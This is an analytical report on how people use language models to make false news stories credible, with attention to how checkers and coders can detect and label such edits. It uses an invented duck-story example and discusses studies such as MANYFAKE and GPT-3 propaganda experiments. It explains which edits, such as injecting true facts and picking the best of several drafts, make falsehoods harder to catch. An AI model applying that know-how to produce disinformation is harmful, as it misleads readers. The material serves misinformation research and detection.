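The checker first establishes whether the person, institution or paper exists, then whether it said what the article reports, and finally whether that statement supports the sentence it is attached to. The first step is usually quick for a professor with a named employer. The second can be much slower. If a politician speaks in public every day, a search that finds no record of a remark doesn't prove that it was invented.

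Scientific references are easier to check, because a paper either exists or doesn't. But *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which examined the reference lists of 50 recent surveys of language-model research, found that fabricated references recombine real bibliographic details into publications that don't exist. A real author and journal are therefore very little evidence that a paper exists, and a checker needs to find the complete reference.

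A famous name on a non-existent paper is poor evidence that the person meant to impress readers, because the model may have supplied the name without being asked. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, found that non-existent references disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent.

A fabricated citation doesn't prove deceit either. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reviews an audit published in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with a fabricated citation rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Possible causes include model errors, deliberate manipulation and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. Many of these papers' authors may have trusted a chatbot and never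 looked up the reference.

Software can help find suspicious references, but it produces many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which had problems ranging from wrong titles to sources that nobody could verify. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references, so more than half of its warnings were wrong. HalluCiteChecker gave the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the problem references. The tools often misread references in PDF files, and their databases have gaps.

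Such errors can easily outnumber real fabrications. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of references were fabricated. Correcting how the citations were extracted and classified reduced the figure to about 0.14%. A "not found" result is therefore a reason to search by hand, and an investigator should not count the reference as fabricated unless that search also fails.

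### Whether invented sources raise belief

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on AI search results with 4,927 US adults, reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). Participants saw real answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, either with or without reference links. Links raised both trust and willingness to share, and broken or hallucinated links did so as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people with less education. When each question was analysed separately, the effect was statistically significant for only the three about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI.

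This is strong evidence that a reference can increase readers' trust even if it isn't genuine, but it is weaker evidence about fake news because the answers were not false stories. An invented link might make readers trust a plausible answer slightly more but have no effect on a claim they already find absurd.

A smaller experiment found less support for invalid sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate its answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random citations taken from answers to other people's questions. Answers with citations earned more trust, but five citations earned no more trust than one.

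The abstract reports that this held even for random citations. In the detailed results, however, participants trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones. When they checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation.

Participants inspected a citation for only 9.77% of the answers that had one, and inspecting meant only holding the mouse over it to see the web address. Invented sources may therefore often go unnoticed. It is less clear that checking lowers trust, because people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

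In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, Song, Suau and colleagues (2025) tested short articles about three false narratives, including the claim that COVID-19 vaccines had created a new blood type. In June 2023, 1,601 people in Spain and the UK each rated three articles. Expert quotations or data raised trust by 0.26 points, on a scale that the paper describes as 1 to 8 in one place and 1 to 7 in another. The result was only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to half a point.

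Song and colleagues added the expert quotations and data only to neutral versions of the articles. Some of these versions didn't assert the false claim. One headline, for example, reported that the EU was investigating whether electric cars emit harmful radiation. They also tested the quotations and data as a single factor, so the gain could have come from authority, added detail or both.

Together, the three experiments make it likely that sources raise trust a little, and that invented sources often have some of the same effect. They don't give a reliable estimate of how much an invented expert raises trust in a fully false news story.

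### Contextual enhancement

The Penn State study defines contextual enhancement as having the model add examples and specific details, which give the story more depth and make it easier to relate to. The MANYFAKE definition also includes background information but doesn't mention making the story relatable. Neither definition requires the details to be false, so contextual enhancement overlaps with fact injection.

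A story with specific details resembles a witness's account. Readers may assume that nobody would bother to invent the colour of a bench, and language models may make a similar inference. In the 2024 study, Wang and colleagues had detection models explain their decisions. When GPT-4o judged false stories to be real, its explanations often included the words "contexts" and "details", though these explanations may not identify what caused its mistakes.

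The evidence on people is indirect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied live text conversations in which people or AI systems argued for positions on UK policy. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners also had great difficulty noticing falsehoods, as their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

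This study can't establish that every invented detail makes a false story more convincing, because the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own. In one condition, they made an AI write at human speed and length, which reduced its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points. The change in speed, length or number of claims could have contributed to that drop. The study also measured agreement with a policy after a conversation, which is quite different from believing that an event in an article took place.

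Contextual enhancement typically leaves a cluster of precise details that have no source and appear nowhere else. An investigator should check whether anyone can confirm them, starting with details that would have left a record, such as a council meeting, a court case or the weather on a given day. A villager's private feelings about the ducks can't be checked against records, so the investigator should mark them "unconfirmed" rather than "false".

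One wrong detail is weak evidence that a story was invented, since honest reporters also get times and names wrong. Several independent details that all turn out to be false are much stronger evidence. For example, carelessness is unlikely to explain a story that mentions a bench that doesn't exist, a bakery in a village without one and a council meeting in a week when the council didn't meet.

### Fact injection

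Fact injection means adding true statements to an existing draft. The Penn State study counts both statements a person adds by hand and statements the model writes. For MANYFAKE, Wang and colleagues describe its purpose as changing how much of the story is factual and making it seem more plausible. Neither definition requires the true statements to be related to the false claim.

A reader who recognises some statements as true probably becomes more willing to believe the rest. But none of the three experiments on trust tested this, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims without separating true background from argument.

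Fact injection is very hard to identify without a log or an earlier draft because it leaves very little trace in the article. A reader can expect to find at most a few accurate sentences that could be deleted without changing the story, and even these may have been in the first draft.

Fact injection adds true statements, so checking whether a statement supports the claim beside it is more useful than checking whether it is true. One test is to delete the statement and ask whether there is now less reason to believe the central claim. Deleting the sentence about mallards living on village ponds, for example, leaves as much evidence as before that the Little Marrow ducks queue.

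The label is also less certain in MANYFAKE than the definition suggests. It means that a model was told to add true statements, and some of the statements it added may be wrong. The model was Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, and a model that small can easily state something false when asked for a fact. Researchers reviewed a sample of the articles before this step, and the automatic checks afterwards measured only length, sentence length, readability and repetition.

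### Style adjustment

The Penn State definition covers any request for a particular style, such as that of a journal paper. MANYFAKE includes only changes to a draft's tone or organisation that make it look more like journalism. Under that definition, turning the duck story into a chatty blog post wouldn't count, even if the intended readers trust blogs more than newspapers. The broader definition is more useful for classifying what people do, as long as they were changing an existing draft.

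Readers learn to associate certain features with careful work, such as the dateline and attributed statements in a news report or the methods section in a scientific paper. A writer can copy these features without doing any of the work.

Song and colleagues found some indirect evidence that a sober style makes a story more believable. Clickbait headlines lowered trust by 0.46 points, and insulting language lowered it by 0.30 in articles that people had written. For the story about electric cars, trust was 0.56 points higher for a neutral version written like a news-agency report than for an emotional version that supported the false claim. But the two versions also differed in how strongly they asserted the claim, so style may explain only part of the gap. For the story about dictionary definitions of "man" and "woman", the neutral version had no such advantage.

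Changing an article's tone can make it more believable without adding any factual claim to check. An investigator can reduce the article to a plain list of its claims and check those without considering the headline or layout. This keeps the style from influencing the result, but only an earlier draft or a log can show that someone adjusted the style.

Some styles add new claims to a story. A dateline is a claim that someone reported from a place. A draft written as a journal paper needs a sample size, results and references, and a model will probably invent them if the person supplies none. In that case, the person asked only for a style but also got invented authorities and details. The log supports the label "style adjustment", but a separate note should record that the new draft contains invented sources.

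### Why true additions are harder to catch

Invented authorities and details give a checker more chances to find a falsehood. Injected facts give the checker more statements to work through and no new falsehood to find. A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that an article makes n checkable claims, k of them false, and that a checker picks m of them at random. The chance of picking at least one false claim is

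P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m claims from n. If one of ten claims is false and the checker picks three, the chance of picking the false one is 30%. With five invented details added, six of the fifteen claims are false, and the chance of picking at least one of them is about 82%. With five injected facts added instead, only one of the fifteen is false, and the chance of picking it falls to 20%.

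Fact-checkers don't normally choose claims at random, and the calculation is a good argument against doing so. If they start with the claim the story depends on, adding true details can't make them less likely to check it. Starting with the claims that are easiest to confirm could be worse than choosing at random, because those are often well-known facts.

In the MANYFAKE study, Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest detector tested, caught stories with invented authorities or added context more easily than stories with injected facts or an adjusted style. GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that invented authorities introduce claims that fail when checked, while injected facts make a story more plausible and a journalistic style removes cues that some detectors use.

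They didn't test this explanation. An analysis of Gemini's reasoning gives it some support, since wrong facts and names appeared most often when the model judged correctly. However, the small model that injected the facts also invented the authorities and details. It may have invented them clumsily, in which case a better writer's inventions would be harder to catch.

The advantage is also most dependable for a person or model that can look things up. In the 2024 competition, GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the few stories with added context, a much smaller share than it caught of the stories with an adjusted style. In MANYFAKE, however, added context was easier to catch than an adjusted style. A model that can't search for information can only compare a detail with what it learned in training. It might recognise that a famous stadium is in the wrong city, but it's unlikely to know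 whether a village pond has a blue bench.

### Additions that seem to fit two labels

**A made-up institute with a made-up statistic** may be authority referencing, contextual enhancement or both. The simplest test is to remove the attribution and see whether any new detail remains. If the added sentence is "The Institute of Pond Behaviour has confirmed the queue", no new detail remains, so only authority referencing applies. If it is "The institute found 73% of the ducks waiting their turn", the invented percentage remains, so both labels apply. An unattributed 73% is contextual enhancement alone.

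MANYFAKE assigns each article only one of the four changes, and the label describes the instruction the model received, so the labels can't show this kind of overlap. An article labelled "authority referencing" may well contain new details too, since an invented expert usually comes with invented statements.

**True background** fits both definitions, because contextual enhancement includes background and fact injection includes any true statement. It is better to classify additions by truth first, counting true ones as fact injection and false ones as contextual enhancement, even if both describe the same thing. Otherwise the categories would mix additions that pass a fact-check with additions that fail it, and nobody could use them to study the asymmetry.

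Adding a true statement to a story counts as fact injection even if the statement is irrelevant. The published definitions don't distinguish the sentence about mallards, which at least concerns ducks, from one giving the correct height of Mount Everest, which would add nothing to the story. A project that needs this distinction should record separately whether the fact supports the central claim, gives background to it or has no bearing on it.

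An added fact can also be falsely linked to the story. Suppose Little Marrow did replace its pond railings last year, and the new draft says the council did so to keep the duck queue in order. The replacement is an injected fact and the reason is an invented detail, so the sentence should have both labels. Labelling it only as fact injection would suggest that every part of it passes a fact-check.

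**An honest appeal to authority** supports a claim by citing a real source and accurately reporting what it said. The appeal is still honest if the source is wrong or the writer relied on it too readily. Under the published definitions, this isn't authority referencing.

A real quotation can still mislead. For example, someone might add a biologist's general remark that ducks learn quickly to the Little Marrow story as though it were about the queue. Repeating only the general remark is fact injection, because the biologist did say it. But if the article claims that the biologist was describing the Little Marrow queue, the endorsement is invented, so authority referencing is the better label. The checker therefore needs to read the original remark in context as well as confirm its wording.

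### How credibility changes differ from rhetorical techniques

Researchers who study propaganda also label what makes a text persuasive, but they usually work from the finished text. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, used a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked phrases that use any of 18 propaganda techniques. They concentrated on six common ones:

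- **Name-calling** labels someone or something as what the audience fears, hates, loves or admires.
- **Loaded language** uses words with strong emotional associations.
- **Doubt** questions the credibility of someone or something.
- **Appeal to fear** builds support for an idea by making people anxious about the alternative.
- **Flag-waving** appeals to strong feeling about a nation or group.
- **Exaggeration or minimisation** makes something seem much larger or smaller than it is.

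These labels apply regardless of whether the text is true or how it was made. "The heroic ducks of Little Marrow" is loaded language whether or not the story about the ducks is true, and whichever draft introduced the adjective. A credibility change is an edit a person made to a draft of a false story. An annotator can recognize loaded language from a single sentence, but needs to know what the earlier draft contained to identify contextual enhancement.

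Adjusting a story's style can also remove techniques such as loaded language. Someone who wants a story to look like a news-agency report may have the model take out its loaded language, and the only trace of the adjustment in the finished article is then the absence of that language. Song and colleagues measured lower trust for clickbait and insults, which is a reason to expect some writers to do this.

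Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 the central claims of 1,000 articles, told them to write propaganda, and used trained classifiers to count the propaganda techniques in the results. All three models used loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving more than human-written propaganda did, and GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often. Because the researchers explicitly asked for a propaganda style, the excess may partly reflect that instruction rather than how models write when someone wants a believable news story.

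The amount of rhetoric also depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 used an average of 24.1 techniques per article, while its most restrained version after further training to prefer neutral writing used 1.8 for the same kind of request. Someone who counted the techniques might mistake this effect of training for evidence that very different people had directed the two sets of articles.

Annotating techniques is difficult even with the text in hand. Jose and colleagues report that the original annotators' agreement on both the phrase and its technique was initially between 0.24 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement, and rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after they reconciled their labels with a third annotator. Automatic classifiers also make mistakes. One flagged name-calling in a sentence that only reported fans calling a goalkeeper "useless". The classifier for doubt agreed so poorly with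 human experts that the researchers left it out of their analysis.

Another approach is to ask the writer. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) pairs each generated claim with its generator's own report of the strategies used. Such a report is part of the process record, so it is closer to a Penn State entrant's account than to an annotator's label. It can still be wrong, since it may list an expert quotation that the model never added. A collection that labels both credibility changes and rhetorical techniques should keep them in separate fields, with the draft or log that supports each change and the phrase that supports each technique.

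## Identifying how a draft was revised and selected

Two people can make the same addition to a false story through very different revision practices. One might ask the model for an invented expert and publish whatever it writes, while another asks for changes several times, compares the versions and then replaces the expert's name by hand.

### The three revision practices

| Revision practice | What the person does | Invented example |
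|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | Makes a series of requests, each changing the latest version | Someone asks for a shorter duck story, then a calmer one |
| Multiple-output selection | Gets several versions and keeps one | Someone gets three duck stories and keeps the second |
| Manual revision | Changes the text without the model | Someone renames the invented duck expert |

In the Penn State study, Wang and colleagues describe iterative refinement as a sequence of prompts that gradually improves a story, but they don't say how many requests that takes. In MANYFAKE, where a model simulated the revision, a single round could be enough. If one round counts, nearly every requested credibility change is also iterative refinement, and the two layers record much the same thing. It is more useful to require at least two follow-up requests, each applied to the latest version.

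Multiple-output selection means choosing among several answers to the same request, whereas in iterative refinement each draft revises the previous one. The published definitions don't cover a person who produces four successive drafts and publishes the second, because that person never asked for alternatives. A coder can label this case iterative refinement and note the return to an earlier draft.

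Both papers define selection as keeping the most convincing version. Coders can rarely tell from a log why someone preferred one version, so they have to count any choice between alternatives as selection.

The Penn State definition of manual revision covers changes to unnatural phrases and details, such as fake-sounding names. It probably doesn't cover correcting a comma, but it gives no minimum size for an edit, so a project needs to set its own. A true fact that someone types into a draft should be labeled both as fact injection, for what the person added, and as manual revision, for how they added it.

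### What each kind of record can show

A finished article seldom shows how it was revised, because a model can write in one attempt what took another person five rounds of revision. Occasionally an edit leaves a trace, such as two names for the same expert because someone changed the name in the first paragraph but missed it in the fifth. But models make similar mistakes, so even this is weak evidence of manual revision.

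A chat log is usually enough to identify iterative refinement, since it contains the requests and the successive drafts. For multiple-output selection, the coder also needs the published article to see which version the person kept. Manual revision doesn't appear in the log, so the coder has to compare the model's last output with the published article and look for differences that no request explains. Even those differences may come from a second chatbot that the log doesn't cover.

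The Levenshtein ratio is one way to measure such differences. It is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and identical texts score 1. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, used it in a study of 1,501 UK adults. Each person received paragraphs that a model had written from their political opinions and had to edit each one until it reflected their view. They changed 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor, with a median ratio of 0.96.

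An edit can be important even when the ratio is close to 1. Changing "40 ducks" to "60 ducks" alters only one character but can make a true statement false, so a coder should read the differences as well as measure them.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how carefully someone read the draft, because a person who changes nothing may have read it closely and approved it, or may not have read it at all. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who didn't know whether a person or a model had written a scientific abstract made smaller edits to the AI-written abstracts than to the human-written ones, by about 63 characters on average. But authors with doctorates edited the AI-written abstracts substantially more.

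A creator's own account can cover edits made outside the chat and the reasons for them, but people forget or leave out steps. The best record combines such an account with a chat log. For *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), students who wrote short stories with ChatGPT each submitted their full chat history and a two-page reflection, so a researcher could check one against the other.

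The Penn State researchers had only the entrants' own accounts, and coders found manual revision in 9% of them. The 23% in the UK study comes from observed edits, so the gap may partly reflect revisions that the Penn State entrants didn't mention. However, the UK researchers had told everyone to edit, and the writers were expressing honest opinions, so the comparison can't show how many edits the Penn State accounts missed.

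### From a log to codes

Suppose an investigator has the complete chat log and the published article for a story about Little Marrow. Two coders work through the record separately.

| Step | What the record shows | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person supplies the claim that the ducks queue for bread and requests an article | False statement expansion |
| 2 | The first draft mentions a blue bench that the person hadn't asked for | None |
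| 3 | The person requests an expert's view, and the model invents Dr Ada Puddle | Authority referencing |
| 4 | The person requests a more sober tone for the new draft | Style adjustment and, with step 3, iterative refinement |
| 5 | The person requests three alternative opening paragraphs and keeps the second | Disputed |
| 6 | The published article calls the expert Dr Ada Poole, a name that isn't in the log | Manual revision |

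The bench was already in the first draft, so it isn't contextual enhancement. Step 4 completes the iterative refinement because it is the second follow-up request and works on the draft from step 3.

The coders disagree about whether step 5 counts as multiple-output selection. The first coder marks it because the person compared alternatives and kept one. The second doesn't, because the published definitions refer to versions of a whole story. The second reading is closer to the published wording, so a project that wants to compare its frequencies with the Penn State figures should follow it. The first reading is better for a study of human involvement, because the person made a choice that affected the article. Such a study should also record whether the person chose a whole story or only part of one.

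The project should keep the coders' original answers, whichever rule it adopts. Coders can settle the final label by discussion, but agreement calculated after that would not measure how often they chose the same label independently.

An investigator who has only the published article would have to record all three revision practices as "unknown". Recording "no" instead would make revision look rarer than it is, especially in a collection where most stories have no log.

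### Measuring agreement between coders

The story above requires eleven yes-or-no decisions, one for each category, and the coders agree on ten. This doesn't show that they are reliable, because most categories are absent from most stories and two people who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of stories on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which we would expect them to agree if each gave as many "yes" answers as they actually did but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

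Suppose that the coders read the logs of 40 stories and decide whether each one shows iterative refinement.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| **First coder: no** | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| **Total** | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The coders agree on 9 + 25 = 34 of the 40 stories, so Pₒ is 34/40, or 0.85. Each coder says "yes" to 12 stories, or 30%, and "no" to the other 70%. By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the stories and "no" to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so Pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64, which means the coders achieved about 64% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

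Forty stories are too few for a precise estimate. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.91, which ranges from rather poor to excellent agreement.

The correction is larger for rare categories. Suppose each coder finds multiple-output selection in 2 of the 40 stories, close to its 4% share in the competition, but they agree on only one of those stories. They give the same answer for 38 stories, or 95%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.47. A project should therefore calculate kappa separately for each category, because a single figure for all eleven could hide very poor agreement on the rare ones.

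The 93.5% agreement Wang and colleagues report for MANYFAKE also needs correcting for chance. The two reviewers flagged 49 of the 480 articles. If each reviewer flagged about 49, chance agreement would be about 82% and kappa about 0.65. If 49 is the number that at least one reviewer flagged, kappa would be about 0.5. Either value is respectable for a difficult judgment, but less impressive than 93.5% sounds.

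A high kappa shows that coders apply the categories consistently, but their answers can still be wrong. Two coders reading the same incomplete account will probably agree that it mentions no manual revision, even if the person rewrote half the story.

### What human selection added to GPT-3's propaganda

Readers in the competition caught manually revised stories less often than any other kind. But entrants chose their own methods, so those stories may have differed in other ways, and comparing categories alone can't show whether revision made them more effective. An experiment that randomly assigns readers to different versions of a story avoids this problem.

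For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in December 2021 with 8,221 US adults. They started with six articles from covert propaganda campaigns probably linked to Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in total.

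The researchers also summarised each original article's main point in a sentence, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Each respondent rated four of these claims without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two topics and rated those claims. The figures below are the shares of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with the claims, averaged over the six topics.

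| What respondents read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All the GPT-3 articles, unedited | 43.5% |
| The GPT-3 articles left after a person removed weak ones | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 52.7% |

Unedited GPT-3 articles, which needed very little human work, raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original propaganda.

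To simulate a human curator, someone read all 18 articles and removed the two that didn't make the intended claim. Agreement rose by 2.1 points, and the remaining gap with the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. A real editor could easily do the same, since it only requires reading the text. The gain is unsurprising, because the survey measured agreement with the intended claim, which the two removed articles didn't make.

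Editing the prompt happens before there is a first draft, so it isn't a revision practice. The researchers replaced the excerpt from the original article with their own clear statement of the claim and corrected the English in the examples. The survey then measured agreement with that statement, which may have given the articles generated from the edited prompts a small advantage.

The 52.7% is the only figure in the table higher than the original propaganda's, and it overstates what an editor could achieve. Goldstein and colleagues chose the best article on each topic by how much agreement it had produced in the survey. That result depends partly on how persuasive the article is and partly on who happened to read it, so choosing the highest favours articles with readers who were already more inclined to agree.

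By a rough calculation, luck could account for up to a third of the 6.3-point gain in agreement from selecting the best article. Each topic had at least seven versions: the original, three GPT-3 articles from the first prompt and three from the edited one. If the survey divided readers evenly, no more than about 390 people read each version, which gives each result a standard error of about 2.5 points. Among three equally persuasive articles, the highest result would then be about 2 points above their true level on average. Luck would account for less of the gain if the articles really differed in persuasiveness.

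An editor also has to choose before any survey results exist, which is hard even for professionals. A Yale news release, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), describes a study in which political practitioners did no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. Hewitt et al. (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and also concluded that it is hard to predict which ones will persuade, though testing helped campaigns find out. An influence operation that could afford surveys might therefore get part of the gain from picking the best of three, while a person choosing by instinct should expect less.

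In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's messages are more persuasive when people choose among them. The experiments, from late 2022, used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to write messages supporting a public smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. In the smoking study, 300 people each read five messages from a pool of 50 and picked the one they thought most likely to persuade. New participants then read either one of the picked messages or one chosen at random from the pool.

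Across both policies, the human choice increased the shift in support by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 1.88, so it only just includes the possibility of no benefit.

Human selection made the messages in the later study about 30% to 40% more effective, compared with 29% for the articles in the propaganda experiment. Relative to a control message, randomly chosen messages in the later study shifted support by 3.62 points on smoking and 1.81 on weapons, while human-selected ones shifted it by 5.04 and 2.35. In the propaganda experiment, picking the best articles increased the effect from 22.0 to 28.3 points. The absolute gain was much smaller in the later study, but the two studies used different measures and the later study's messages had much smaller effects overall. Human choice may therefore be more useful than the small absolute gain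 suggests, although the estimate is very uncertain and people in the later study had five messages to choose from instead of three.

### What people add to newer models

Discarding bad drafts probably helps less with current models than it did with GPT-3. It is harder to establish whether people still improve the good ones.

In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers each wrote a paragraph without help, then could edit one generated by Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o. They preferred the AI paragraph, including any edits they had made, in 63% of cases. In June 2026, 7,996 new readers gave their views on political proposals before and after reading a selection of both kinds of paragraph. The AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' views by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the unaided ones.

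Almost all of this advantage came from cases where the AI had greatly changed how readers perceived the writer, for instance by making the writer seem more confident or better informed. The advantage was 2.87 points in those cases and not significant where the AI had changed perceptions little. The result mainly reflects the model's writing, since people had left most of the AI paragraphs unedited. The study didn't test whether edited paragraphs persuaded readers more than unedited ones, but readers' perceptions of the writers changed similarly when the researchers used the unedited versions.

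People may also edit too little to make much difference. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some saw a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, something most writers had said they didn't want. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited.

In live conversation, newer models can persuade better than skilled people, without human help. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite competitive debaters and found that AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then had about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which wasn't statistically significant. If people gain so little from seeing a stronger persuader's words, they may also struggle to improve those words by editing,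 but the study didn't test this.

A model's advantage in conversation may not carry over to articles. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people, but it found that interactive exchanges were more persuasive than single messages when other factors were equal. The analysis included few studies, so it could easily have missed differences between models or settings.

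A person may contribute more by supplying ideas than by correcting sentences. Hosanagar and Ahn had 285 students write one story alone and a second with ChatGPT, for which they were randomly assigned to one of three ways of working. In one group, the model did everything and students could only accept or reject its output. In another, students came up with the idea and outline, and the model wrote and edited the story. In the third, students worked with the model at every stage.

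The change in quality between the two stories was 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale for students who only approved the model's output than for those who worked with the model throughout. Approving alone didn't save time overall either. Students who supplied just the idea and outline did about as well as those who worked with the model throughout, so human involvement in the later stages made no measurable difference.

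The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, and its readers rated how good the stories were as fiction, not whether they believed them. A current model may need less help with ideas. None of these studies compared belief in human-edited and unedited versions of false news stories written by a current model, so the effect of manual revision on belief is still unknown.

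## Building a test collection from the strategies

The Penn State competition produced too few stories to test detectors on the rarer strategies. Only five of its 252 stories had injected facts, so classifying one more of them correctly would raise a detector's score on that strategy by 20 percentage points. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published MANYFAKE, a collection of 6,798 articles that language models wrote using the strategies the entrants had described. It has more than 1,100 articles for each starting method and about 1,700 for each credibility change.

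### The five levels

| Level | What it corresponds to | How MANYFAKE carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The eight competition topics | One model assigns a topic to the claim, and another labels the finished article in case the topic has drifted |
| Falsity | Starting method | Six strategies: direct prompting, false statement expansion, style imitation and the three forms of fact distortion |
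| Optimization | Credibility change | One of the four changes, chosen at random |
| Iteration | Iterative refinement or multiple-output selection | The model applies the change one to three times in a row, or writes three versions and keeps one |
| Finalization | Manual revision | Fixed rules remove metadata, explanations and notes that the story is fictional |

The Three Stooges article, for example, combines false statement expansion with authority referencing, repeatedly citing a national archive of live entertainment that the model seems to have invented.

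Wang and colleagues started with 4,000 claims that Snopes had fact-checked, 2,000 true and 2,000 false. They left out claims with vague ratings such as "mixture" and "unproven" but kept those rated "mostly false", so some of the false claims contain a little truth. They used the false claims for false statement expansion and the true ones for fact distortion.

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the first drafts for every strategy except style imitation. For that, the team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because the model had to open links to the articles it was imitating. If imitations are easier or harder to detect than other stories, the cause could be the model and not the strategy. The small Qwen model later revised all the drafts, which may have reduced the difference between the two models' writing.

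Topics could have caused a similar problem. If most of the distorted stories were about health and most of the directly prompted ones about technology, a detector that worked better on technology stories would appear to be better at catching direct prompting. The team prevented this by discarding articles until every strategy had the same number on each topic, which left 1,133 articles per strategy.

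### Whether the stories are false

The two researchers who reviewed 480 first drafts, with 93.5% agreement, flagged 49 of them:

- 7 in which the model refused to write anything untrue
- 7 that admitted to being fictional
- 17 that corrected the false statement
- 18 that nobody could confirm as true or false

The team then used keywords and a model to remove the first three kinds from the whole collection, and reports a pass rate of 96% for the sample after this cleaning. They appear to have calculated this figure from the first review rather than reviewing the sample again. Removing 31 of the 480 drafts leaves 449, of which 431, or 96.0%, had no flag. This is the rate we'd expect if the filters caught every draft of those three kinds, but the paper doesn't report how many they missed.

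The team kept unverifiable drafts like these 18, so if the sample is typical, about 270 articles in MANYFAKE cannot be shown to be false.

Nobody checked whether the injected "facts" were true either. The team asked only for general statements, which a small model is less likely to get wrong. Any mistake would still make the article easier to detect for a reason unrelated to the strategy.

A model told to write a misleading story may still write a true one. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, asked four models to write misleading narratives about recent events, and kept those that a model judge rated credible and worth sharing. Two annotators audited 150 of these texts and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. They often disagreed about whether a text was true or unverifiable, but agreed completely on which ones were problematic.

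MANYFAKE is less vulnerable to this because two-thirds of its articles start from a claim with a known verdict. The other third were made by direct prompting and style imitation, without anyone specifying what should be false, so a checker has to search the whole article for a falsehood.

A check of each claim would settle many of these cases. Huang and colleagues had an AI agent with web search check articles that models had written as misinformation. On average, it found support for about 10% to 53% of the claims in invented articles, depending on how the model had produced them, and for 25% to 83% of the claims in articles rewritten from accurate reports. The checks cost about 18 cents per article, so checking all of MANYFAKE would cost roughly $1,200. The agent would make mistakes and could do little with claims that have no public record to check against, but it could flag articles in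 which it found no false claim so that a person could read them.

Using Snopes also means that the fact-checks may be in the detectors' training data. A model trained on web pages could have memorized the fact-check saying that the Three Stooges never played the Super Bowl. This may be one reason the strongest detectors did best on false statement expansion. Kanaan and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing events that took place after the tested models' training data ended. A collection built that way needs regular replacement, because newer models' training data will cover those events.

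### Replacing the person with a model

People in the competition chose between versions by their own judgement, whereas in MANYFAKE the model that wrote the three versions also selected one as the most convincing. The team didn't test whether people would have agreed with the model's selection.

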